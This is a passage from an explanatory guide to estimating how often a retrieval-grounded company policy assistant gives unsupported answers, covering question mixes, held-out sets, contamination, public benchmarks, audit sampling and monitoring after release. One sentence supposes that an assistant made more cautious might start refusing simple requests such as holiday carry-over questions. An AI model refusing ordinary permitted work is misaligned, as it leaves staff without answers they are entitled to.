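The estimated failure rate in everyday use is 2.7%, or about 270 bad answers among next year's 10,000. The rate on the hard questions alone is 14%, which is much too high an estimate for everyday use, while the estimate from the original test was zero.

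The 2.7% figure assumes that the assistant's true error rate on ordinary questions is zero. The upper bound on that rate was 4.2%, allowing for shared documents and a judge that catches 70% of errors. Ordinary questions could therefore raise the figure by as much as 3.5 points (83% of 4.2%), to 6.2%. Chance variation in the hard questions has a smaller effect, about 1.1 points in either direction.

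The estimate also assumes that the hard questions in the test are as difficult as real ones of the same kind. Testers may write false premises that no employee would come up with, or miss the ordinary ones that employees believe. Using real questions from the logs avoids this problem when there are enough of them.

To estimate the shares, someone has to search the documents for each question in the sample, because nobody can tell from the taxi question alone that the policies don't answer it. If 30 of 300 real questions have no answer, the true share is probably between 7% and 14%, so these questions contribute between 1.4 and 2.8 points instead of exactly 2.0. A company that hasn't launched its assistant could use old emails to the personnel department, though people may ask software things they wouldn't ask a colleague.

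### When the mix is unknown

Without any information about the mix of questions, the company can conclude only that the everyday rate is between the lowest and highest measured rates, here 0% and 20%. It can still work out how common hard questions would have to be to push the overall rate above 1%. If the different kinds of hard questions occur in the same proportions as in the test, 14% of hard questions get an unsupported answer. Even with no errors on ordinary questions, the overall rate then exceeds 1% once hard questions make up more than about 7% of the total. The personnel department may well know whether that is likely.

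Two versions can also be compared without knowing the mix of questions staff ask, if one has a lower error rate on every kind of question. Otherwise, the mix matters. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of ordinary questions and 10% of hard ones, and the new version fails on 2% and 5%. The new version is better only if more than a sixth of real questions are hard. A company that looked only at the hard questions would switch, and could end up with more bad answers than before.

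This is one reason to include plenty of ordinary questions, even though most of them reveal nothing. They make up most of what people ask, so a small change in their error rate can outweigh a large improvement elsewhere. The legal study's results on false premises also suggest that testers are not very good at guessing where a system will fail. If developers respond to a bad result on hard questions by making the assistant more cautious, ordinary questions will show whether it has started refusing simple requests, such as how much holiday people can carry over.

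## Held-out and newly written question sets

Developers usually respond to a failed question by fixing the answer to that question. Suppose the assistant answers that there is no limit on taxi fares, and a developer adds a line to its prompt: "If asked about taxis, reply that the policies give no limit." The assistant passes the taxi question but may still make the same mistake about parking. If the testers rerun their questions, the score will improve more than the answers staff receive. To learn how the assistant handles new questions, they need a held-out set of questions that the developers have neither seen nor tuned the system against.

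### How a test set stops measuring new questions

Public test sets often end up in training data, a problem researchers call contamination. People copy the questions and answers onto websites, model developers collect text from those websites, and a later model may repeat an answer it has memorised.

The company's 300 questions are private, so tuning is the more likely problem. A retrieval system has many settings, such as the chunk size and the number of passages the model receives. If the developers try chunk sizes until all 300 questions pass, they will choose one that keeps together the paragraphs those questions need but may still split other paragraphs badly. This can happen even if the developers never read the questions, because the score after each change is enough to guide them.

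A team can also test many versions and report only the best result. Suppose several systems each answer 100 questions, and each has a true unsupported-answer rate of 10%. Their observed rates will differ by chance, so the lowest will usually be below 10%. The table assumes the systems' errors are independent, and its last column gives the chance that the 95% upper bound calculated from the lowest observed rate is below the true rate.

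| Equally good systems | Errors made by the best, on average | Chance that its bound is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 11% |
| 20 | 4.8 | 38% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 91% |

If 20 systems all have a true error rate of 10% and each answers the same 100 questions, the one with the fewest errors appears to have an error rate of about 5%. On another 100 questions, it would make about ten errors, like the others.

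The same thing could have produced the policy assistant's clean result. A version with a true error rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error, but if the company tried 20 such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one did. (The real chance is probably lower, since versions of one assistant tend to fail on the same questions.)

The simplest remedy is to choose the best version and then test it on 300 new questions. If it makes no errors, the bound of 0.99% applies again. The company could also keep the old questions and account for the 20 attempts by dividing the 5% chance that the bound is wrong by 20, which raises the bound to 2.0%. But this works only if the company settled on all 20 versions before testing any of them. Developers rarely do this, because they look at each result before deciding what to change next.

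### Reusing a held-out set

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how badly this kind of feedback can mislead. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 features and a label chosen at random, so no classifier could predict the labels of new examples more than 50% of the time. They then kept features that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the strongest 500. This classifier scored about 63% on the held-out examples, because they had used those examples to choose its features.

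Their solution puts a program between the developer and the held-out set. The developer submits a system, and the program compares the system's scores on the training and held-out examples. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Each noisy score uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the developer needs a new held-out set. In the experiment, the program correctly reported an accuracy of about 50%.

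This allows far more reuse than an ordinary held-out set does, but it needs a lot of data. With 10,000 held-out examples, the program treated scores as close if they differed by less than about four percentage points. With 300 questions, the same rule would raise that threshold to about 23 points. Rates near zero vary less, so a threshold of perhaps five points might be enough for the policy assistant, but that is still several times the error rate the company wants to rule out.

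The method also protects only against information that leaks through the score. Developers learn most about what went wrong by reading the failed questions, but once they have read them, they can tune the system to those questions directly. The company is probably better off using its 300 questions for development and writing new ones for each major release.

### Documents the model already knows

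An evaluation of a retrieval system can hold out both questions and documents. New questions about the same 60 policies show whether the assistant works beyond the old questions, but not whether it will work on next year's policies, because the developers chose its chunk size and other settings while working with the current ones.

To test that, the company could keep 12 of its 60 policies from the developers and add them to the index just before the test. Five questions on each would give 60 answers. If all are supported, the upper bound on the rate of unsupported answers is 4.9% when the answers are independent, but 22% when each policy counts as a single observation. Holding out a fifth of the policies could therefore still leave a wide bound, so it may be better to wait and test each new policy as it arrives.

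Another problem with public documents is that the model may have been trained on them. As in the Berlin example, it can then answer correctly from memory, and the test will count those answers as retrieval successes.

One way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to ask the questions without any documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of web search that includes questions such as where Yoko Ono's spouse was born. On one large group of these questions, Gemini models available at the time scored 30% without search and only 38% with it, so much of the 38% may have come from memory.

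They later removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. This makes the test more useful, but another model may still know some of the remaining answers. Cheng and colleagues explain that a question is certain to require search only if its answer is missing from the model's training data, which is hard to guarantee for many models trained on different data. An evaluator can instead run every model with and without documents and report both scores.

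New documents reduce the problem, although an article published yesterday can repeat facts that are ten years old. Private documents are usually safer. This company's carry-over limit should not be in any public model's training data, but a model may still answer correctly by giving a common value, as with 31 March. Altered documents, such as the earlier copy of the index with a six-day limit, also make correct guesses less likely, because a common value is unlikely to match the new figure.

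### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, which Google researchers launched in December 2024, is the best-known test of grounding with a private half. It has 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each example contains a web document, a human-written request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be up to 32,000 tokens long. They cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, but the requests don't require mathematics or expert knowledge.

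The model received the right document with every request, so the test didn't cover search. Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each decided whether an answer was fully grounded, and a single unsupported claim failed it. An answer too vague to meet the request also failed, which stopped models from gaining points by saying very little. The score was the share of answers that passed, averaged across the three judges.

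Jacovi and colleagues accept that models may have trained on the documents, but they give three arguments in the test's defense. The first is that the requests are new, which stopped applying to half of them on the day of the launch, when Google DeepMind (2024) published them. The second is that the test measures use of the document rather than knowledge. This is weaker than it sounds, because the judges only compare the answer with the document and can't tell whether the model remembered a fact or read it. The third is that all leading models train on the web, so none has an unfair advantage. This supports the ranking but not the scores themselves, which could be too high for every model.

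#### The public and private halves

If later models train on the public half, they should score higher on it than on the private half. The launch results show how large the gap can be without contamination, since the nine models tested then could not have trained on unpublished requests. Averaged over the three judges, and before vague answers were removed, eight of the nine scored within 2.3 percentage points on the two halves. The ninth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 78.3% on the public half and 72.3% on the private half. Five of the nine did better on the private half.

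That six-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce for one model, but it is less surprising as the largest gap among nine models. The private half may contain more requests that are hard for this model. A similar gap in a newer model would therefore be only weak evidence of contamination.

The gap is also hard to measure precisely. For a model that scores around 70%, two halves of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points, and smaller differences will often go undetected.

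Published scores for newer models don't allow even this comparison, because they combine the two halves. If training on the public half raised a model's score on it by ten points, the combined score would rise by five, and readers couldn't tell this from real progress. Publishing the two scores separately would take no extra work and reveal no private questions.

#### The same questions with new judges

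Version 2, released in December 2025, kept all the requests and documents but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, using a revised prompt. Cheng and colleagues compared the old and new judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 320 responses. The percentages below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for the old judges with the original prompt and the new judges with the revised one.

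| Judge | Version | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 29% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 68% | 27% |

People accepted 79% of the responses. The old judges passed 86% on average and the new ones 70%, so switching to the new judges lowers the score on these responses by about 16 points. The new judges catch many more errors but also reject many good answers, and their scores are about as far below the human figure as the old judges' scores were above it. The selection problem also applies here on a small scale, because Cheng and colleagues tried 13 combinations of judge and prompt on these same 320 responses and kept the two that did best. The new judges may therefore be slightly less accurate than the table suggests.

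The highest score was 83.6% at the first launch, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A year later it was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. The lower top score does not show that models had become less faithful to documents. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), though all of these models now have successors.

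#### Who runs the test

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) says that Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, owns the private questions, tests the models and hosts the results. This keeps the questions away from most people who might tune a model on them, but Kaggle belongs to Google, and VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* describes it as the company's data science unit. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* objects that Google both runs the benchmark and competes in it, and calls for replication by researchers with no ties to an AI company.

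The objection is fair, though there is no evidence that anyone misused the private half. Having both Google and OpenAI models among the judges may offset some bias. In version 1, judges generally scored their own models' answers higher than others', by an average of 3.2%. The two judges in version 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, placed second and third in that version's first results.

### Vectara's new articles

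Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-grounded systems, replaced the test material for its leaderboard. Vectara instructs models to summarise articles using only the text provided. HHEM, a detector the company also sells, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

By late 2025 the best models scored so similarly on the original 1,000 articles that the leaderboard could barely separate them. Many of the old passages also came from existing research datasets, so models may have seen them in training. Vectara's new set, which it keeps private, has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up.

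The measured rates were "much higher than before". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

The new articles are longer and harder than the old ones, and the prompt is different, so the rise can't be confidently attributed to contamination of the old articles. Vectara found higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally for longer articles, so difficulty probably explains a good part of the rise. To measure the effect of newness alone, Vectara would have to write new articles that matched the old ones in length and difficulty and test the same models on both with the same prompt.

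The larger set gives more precise rates, but adding articles can't correct the detector's mistakes. With 7,700 articles, the 95% interval around 3.3% extends about 0.4 percentage points in each direction, compared with 1.1 points for 1,000 articles.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. Its announcement ends by offering readers the detector and a second product that corrects hallucinations, and high rates make both more attractive. The rates may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them by relabeling a sample of the articles, which are private.

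Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of the requests in FACTS Grounding, more than twice its hallucination rate on the leaderboard. Both tests use documents of up to 32,000 tokens and keep at least some of them private, but they set different tasks and use different judges. A company choosing a model can't treat either figure as an estimate of the error rate it would see in its own use.

### What secrecy costs

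A private question set can contain errors that nobody outside will notice. When an expert checked samples from RefusalBench, between 7% and 12% of the questions were faulty. In a private set with that many errors, a good system would lose points for correct answers, and its developers could not contest the scoring.

Publishing a random sample of a test set lets people judge the quality of the part that stays private. FACTS Grounding's public and private halves are a balanced random split of one pool, so outsiders can learn about the private half by checking the public one. If someone examines 100 random public examples and finds no mistakes, the rule of three implies that at most about 3% of the public half is faulty, and the private half is probably similar. The company could let its staff make the same kind of check by publishing 50 of its 300 questions with the answers and the judge's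 verdicts, then retiring them.

Another option is to keep the questions secret only until the test is over. For its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, TREC took recent queries from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine shortly before research groups had to submit their answers. The groups could not have tuned their systems on these questions, and few models could have trained on them. The questions were more realistic than ones that testers invent from documents, because people had typed them into a search engine. TREC publishes the questions and the human judgments afterwards, so anyone can check them. However, only the questions were new, because the web pages came from a public collection that was several years old.

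With timed release, every round needs new questions, which may be easier or harder than the last ones. If the assistant's error rate falls from 3% to 2% between two rounds, the assistant may have improved or the questions may have been easier. The company can find out which by keeping a copy of the old version, with its old index, and running both versions on the new questions.

A third party can hold the questions and run the test, to keep the questions from developers. But testing a hosted model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, so their secrecy depends on what the developer has agreed to do with them. If the company being tested pays the third party and can decide whether to publish, the published results may also be a favourable selection.

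Preregistration deals with that kind of selection, and the 2024 study of legal research tools used it. Before the test, the evaluator writes down the plan and deposits it where nobody can quietly change it. For the policy assistant, the plan would name the version, the date of the index, the source and number of the questions, the judge and its prompt, the treatment of partial support and refusals, and the pass mark. The questions can stay secret if the evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. The evaluator can then release the questions later so that readers can confirm they are the same.

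A registered plan makes it harder to drop inconvenient questions or change the pass mark after seeing the results. It doesn't address contamination, and a company can still register ten tests and announce only the one that went well. If the register is public, readers can see the other nine and ask for their results.

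## Choosing which answers people should check

Someone still has to check the answers to new questions, but people can read only a few hundred of the 10,000 that the policy assistant will write next year. An automated judge can check them all, but it makes mistakes. In two-stage auditing, the judge screens every answer, and people then check the answers it flagged and a random sample of the ones it passed.

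Error rate = (errors among flagged answers + number of unflagged answers × error rate in the unflagged sample) ÷ all answers

Suppose the company switches to a stricter judge, which flags 400 of the 10,000 answers. People check all 400 and confirm that 100 are unsupported. They also check 300 of the other 9,600 and find no errors, so the estimated error rate is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1.0%.

If the people are right, the true error rate for these 10,000 answers is at least 1.0%, because they found 100 errors. It could be higher. They found no errors in the sample of 300 unflagged answers, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.99% among all the unflagged answers, or about 95 missed errors. The upper bound is therefore about 195 errors, or nearly 2.0%. A single error in the unflagged sample would have represented 32 answers, raising the estimate to 1.3% and the upper bound to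 2.5%.

Checking 700 answers drawn at random from all 10,000 would have taken the same effort. If the true error rate is 1%, that sample would contain about seven errors, giving an upper bound of 1.9%, so using the judge did not improve the upper bound. It did raise the lower bound, which would be only 0.5% with the random sample, and it helped the company find 100 errors to correct instead of about seven.

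The audit also measures how well the judge detects errors, without a separate calibration set. The judge caught 100 errors out of at most 195, so its sensitivity is at least 51%. The people checking answers should receive flagged and unflagged ones mixed together, without the judge's verdicts, so that the verdicts don't anchor them.

### Why checking only flagged answers is not enough

If people had checked only the 400 flagged answers, they would know that a quarter of the flags were right, but not how many of the other 9,600 answers were wrong. The assistant's error rate would be 1.05% if five errors had gone unflagged and 10% if 900 had, but checking the flagged answers would give the same result in both cases.

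*K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for Korean financial chatbots, estimates a deployed service's hallucination rate from flagged answers alone. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for errors of any kind. Experts inspected 434 of those and found hallucinations in 224, or 52%. The reported rate of 21.9% applies that share to all 960 and assumes that the other 1,305 answers contained no hallucinations. If 5% of them did, the rate would be about 25%.

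False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, as *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains for labels that an AI model assigns to data. Few items are flagged, so reading some of them quickly shows how many were flagged by mistake. Misses are a few percent of the very large unflagged group, so most of what people read there will be correct. If the company's judge had missed 50 errors, a random sample of 300 unflagged answers would contain one or two on average, and about a fifth of such samples would contain none.

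### The cardiology guidelines study

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked both flagged and accepted claims. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines without retrieval, and GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims. For each claim about the guidelines, the system fetched the five closest passages, and GPT-4.1-mini marked the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search set-ups, and GPT-4.1-mini marked claims as refuted 606 times.

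They audited all 606 flagged claims by hand, and a doctor confirmed the errors. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, so the checker was wrong to flag them. The other 87 followed a different source or a different version of the guideline.

To find out what the checker had missed, they drew 300 of the claims it had marked as supported and gave them to a second judge, GPT-5.4, which disputed 11. The doctor then reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict.

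| Second judge's verdict | Share of the 300 claims | Claims reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the checker | 289/300 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Disputed the claim | 11/300 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |

Weighting each error rate by its group's share gives

289/300 × 2.2% + 11/300 × 27.3% = 3.2%

with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Simply pooling the 100 reviewed claims would give 5.0%, because it ignores the fact that the doctor reviewed every disputed claim but fewer than a third of the others.

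Pooling would overstate the rate by a factor of 1.6 according to Masimov and colleagues' own figures, although they write that the factor is roughly three. Pooling triples the weight of the disputed claims, which make up 11% of the reviewed claims but only 3.7% of the 300. The rate would triple only if all the errors were among the disputed claims.

The 3.2% they call a miss rate is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, not the share of errors that the checker missed. They project it onto all 14,274 accepted claims, which gives about 452 errors. If that is right, the checker caught 284 of 736 errors, a sensitivity of only 39%. Given the interval for the miss rate, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 23% to 75%.

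The projection is rough for other reasons too. The checker had marked all 300 claims as supported, but the study also counts unverifiable claims as accepted, and those may be wrong more often. Only one doctor reviewed the accepted claims, judging whether each was clinically correct, so a true claim that isn't in the guidelines would have passed. Because GPT-5.4 answered from memory, the results measure how well the checking worked but not how often a retrieval-grounded assistant makes errors.

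Pooling can distort a rate even more. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) re-checked 90 of 1,400 labels on the tasks of a cybersecurity benchmark, sampling more heavily from categories that seemed likely to contain mistakes. It found two wrong labels, both among the 25 checked in a category of 149. Pooling gives an error rate of 2.2%, while weighting by category size gives 0.85%.

### Sampling more where errors are likely

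Dividing answers into groups, or strata, and sampling each at its own rate is stratified sampling. The weights can also be attached to single errors:

Estimated number of errors = sum of 1 ÷ (probability of checking that answer), over all errors found

Suppose the company's judge also reports its confidence, and people check half as many answers passed with high confidence as answers passed with low confidence.

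| Group | Answers | Checked | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Passed with doubts | 1,600 | 200 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Passed with confidence | 8,000 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The estimate is 132 errors, or 1.3%. Without weights it would be 104 out of 700, or 15%.

This plan found four errors that the judge had missed, but it raises the upper bound. People checked only 100 of the 8,000 confident passes, so the 8,000 could contain up to 236 errors. That puts the bound at about 3.7%, before allowing for chance in the middle group. A single error among those 100 would have raised the estimate from 1.3% to 2.1%.

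For the most precise estimate of the rate, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

number of answers in the group × √(r(1 − r))

where r is the group's error rate. This is Neyman allocation, named after a statistician. If the three rates are 25%, 2% and 0.1%, the best split of 700 checks is about 190, 240 and 270. The safest group gets the most checks because it is so large. Checking all 400 flagged answers makes sense if the company wants to correct them, but it is more than the estimate needs.

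The company doesn't know these rates in advance, and using the judge's confidence to guess them can go wrong. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had already marked as supported or unsupported by the cited evidence. They divided each system's answers into ten strata by an automatic score and simulated audits of 250 answers. For most systems, sampling every stratum at the same rate cut the squared error by a third to two-thirds compared with a plain random sample.

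They then used the scores to decide how many answers to check in each stratum. This cut the squared error further for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one. The automatic scores for that system's top stratum were close to 1, so the rule reduced the checks there from 25 to five, but only 77% of the stratum's answers were supported. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the same sampling rate in every stratum. That is sensible for systems with many errors, but when errors are as rare as the policy assistant's seem to be, nearly all the checked answers would be good.

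A sampling rule that finds many errors can be poor at estimating their rate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling rules on DistilBERT, a small, old model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With 200 checks on a set of 50,000 reviews, plain random sampling found about 22 errors and one stratified rule found 79. But the stratified rule gave the least accurate estimates of the seven, while plain random sampling was among the best. The model was wrong on about one review in ten, so random sampling found plenty of errors on which to base an estimate.

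### Errors that a sampling rule misses

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual answers or questions. Testers draw them from a distribution that favours likely errors, and multiply each error by

probability in ordinary use ÷ probability under the sampling rule

The estimate is right on average if every possible error has some chance of selection. Suppose testers think that most confabulations involve numbers and check only answers that contain a number. They will never find a confabulation such as "there is no limit on taxi fares", and weighting cannot correct for errors that never enter the sample.

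A very small chance of selection is not much better. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 answers wrongly deny that a rule exists, and the testers check one in 200 of the answers without numbers. About 90% of such audits will find none of the 20. In the rest, each error the testers find counts as 200 and adds two percentage points to the estimated error rate, although all 20 together contribute only 0.2 points to the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many audits, but the company will run only one.

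*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same limit in a method that deliberately makes a model fail more often. Reweighting can use only the failures that the altered model produces, and that model may rarely produce some failures that matter in the original. Reserving a fixed share of the checks, perhaps a third, for a simple random sample of all answers is a partial safeguard.

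### The five-nines study

Importance sampling can work very well under the right conditions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to measure rare failures on school mathematics questions. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.) They wrote nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 questions from each. One template gives the total number of balls a juggler has, the fraction that are golf balls and the fraction of those that are blue, and asks how many blue golf balls there are.

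Three small models each answered a question several times, and the majority answer was taken as the model's answer. The failures were highly concentrated. On the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the second fraction was 2/7.

The method uses this concentration in four steps:

1. Draw questions at random, and let a program compare the model's answers with the correct ones.
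2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that appear in the failures.
3. Draw new questions with these probabilities and update them again, for ten rounds in total.
4. Mix in some of the original distribution, so that every question keeps a chance of selection, and estimate the failure rate from the weighted failures.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, the estimated failure rate was 0.061%, with a standard error of about 1% of that figure. Plain random sampling would need about 16 million questions for the same precision, while this method needed about 1 million. Kim and colleagues describe a relative error of around 1% as typical for failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, though it reached 5% in one of the rarest cases.

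The largest saving was 156-fold, for one model on one template. The saving was less than 20-fold for every other pair of model and template, and less than twofold for several. These figures count each question once, although the model answered it up to 24 times.

Despite the title, the lowest failure rate they measured was 0.017%, which is above the 0.01% that four nines requires. They excluded nine pairs from the main comparison because those pairs had no failures in the first 100,000 questions, and the method can't learn until it finds some failures.

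### From templates to documents

The template in this test gives every possible question a known probability, but nobody can list all the questions that staff might ask the policy assistant. The company could instead sample from a log of past questions, and its results would then describe the questions in that log.

Checking the answers is a bigger obstacle. A program can compare a number with the correct one almost without error, but a judge of open-ended answers makes mistakes. If 0.06% of answers were wrong, a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate would flag about 60 good answers for every bad one. The method would then learn which questions cause false alarms, and would estimate very precisely how often the judge flags answers rather than how often answers are wrong. People could check the answers instead, but even the smallest version in the study used 5,000 questions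 just to locate the failures.

Users also receive a single answer rather than a majority vote. Voting removes random errors and leaves the consistent ones, so the remaining failures are more concentrated. The savings were generally smaller with fewer votes, and Kim and colleagues say the method may work less well without voting.

Importance sampling can be used with open-ended answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used it to estimate how often models give harmful responses to dangerous requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. Both estimates used the same definition of harm, so the comparison tests the sampling method but not how the responses were scored.

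The company could use the five-nines method on the part of its documents that resembles a template. If the travel policy has a table of hotel limits by city and staff grade, software can generate thousands of questions from it and check the figures in the answers automatically. Errors may well cluster around one badly formatted row. The result would apply only to table lookups, not to questions such as whether a delayed flight counts as working time.

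### Stopping when the results look good

People who check answers in batches may be tempted to stop at the first good result. Suppose 2% of answers are unsupported, and a company wants to report a rate of 1% or less. It plans to check 300 answers, but after every 100 it calculates the rate across all answers checked so far, and it stops as soon as that rate is 1% or lower.

A fixed sample of 300 would produce such a rate about 15% of the time. The two extra looks would raise that to 45%. They would also lower the average reported rate from 2% to 1.6%, because the test stops when the observed rate happens to be low and continues otherwise.

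An upper bound has the same problem. With the pass marks described earlier, testers who extend the sample after each failure raise the chance of passing an assistant with a 1% error rate from 5% to about 9%. If they keep extending the sample until they have allowed six errors, the chance reaches about 14%.

Sequential tests account for these extra looks. In a group sequential test, the testers fix the number of looks in advance and set a stricter limit at each one. The simplest method is to divide the 5% by the number of looks. With three looks, the first look then requires 408 error-free answers instead of 299.

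*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied a less conservative version to results for 206 models that process images and text. Stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 percentage points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. The savings would be smaller for a policy assistant with an error rate near 1%, which needs a much narrower margin. This version also uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable when errors are rare.

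Testers who want to be able to stop at any time can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often they check the results. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary interval, which is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand. The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider. One version, which uses a prior with a mean error rate of 1%, gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.5% after 300 answers with no errors, compared with 0.99% for a fixed sample. The bound is valid even if the prior is wrong, but testers must choose the prior before they start.

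Another approach is to stop checking answers once the estimate is precise enough, whether the result is good or bad. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine test settings, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials with little effect on the scores. However, it stopped when an interval was less than five percentage points wide, and an ordinary interval around zero errors gets that narrow after fewer than 100 answers. A safeguard for rare events makes the tool five times as strict when the measured score is below 1%. A good assistant's share of supported answers is close to 100%, so the safeguard would apply only if the company scored errors as 1 and supported answers as 0.

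Using early results to decide which answers to check next can also make confidence intervals too narrow. When Liu and colleagues used a pilot sample to decide how many more answers to check in each stratum, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate only 75% to 91% of the time.

### Checking after release

After release, the company can sample from the questions staff actually ask instead of guessing the mix. *RAGScope* (2026) recommends sending the riskiest answers to a reviewer and regularly auditing a sample of those the system accepts automatically, which makes two-stage auditing routine.

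Suppose people check every flagged answer and 50 random unflagged ones each month. If a new model raises the error rate among unflagged answers from 0.5% to 5%, the next month's 50 checks have a 92% chance of including at least one error. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is 64%, so smaller changes may take several months to show up.

The company also has to decide how many errors should trigger an investigation. *RAGOps* (2025) recommends setting such thresholds in advance and sending the system back to offline testing when it crosses a threshold. If a single error is enough, the company will investigate in about 22% of months even when the error rate stays at 0.5%. Requiring two errors reduces this to 2.6%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a rise to 5% within a month from 92% to 72%. Even with the two-error rule, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year of monthly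 checks is about 27%.

Automated measures can be checked far more often, but they vary even when nothing is wrong. *Re:CAP* (2026), which monitors whether a system's searches find the necessary evidence, first measures how much its signals change when the same system runs repeatedly. It treats any smaller change as unresolved, not as proof that the system is stable. If a team replaces the judge or the model that writes the answers, it has to measure this variation again before trusting the signals.

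When the system changes, earlier human checks may no longer reflect how often it confabulates. If the company installs a new model in July, the 300 unflagged answers that people checked from January to June all came from the old one. If people check 50 of the new model's unflagged answers in July and find no confabulations, the upper bound on the confabulation rate among its unflagged answers is 5.8%. It therefore makes sense to check more unflagged answers in the first month after a change and fewer once results have accumulated.
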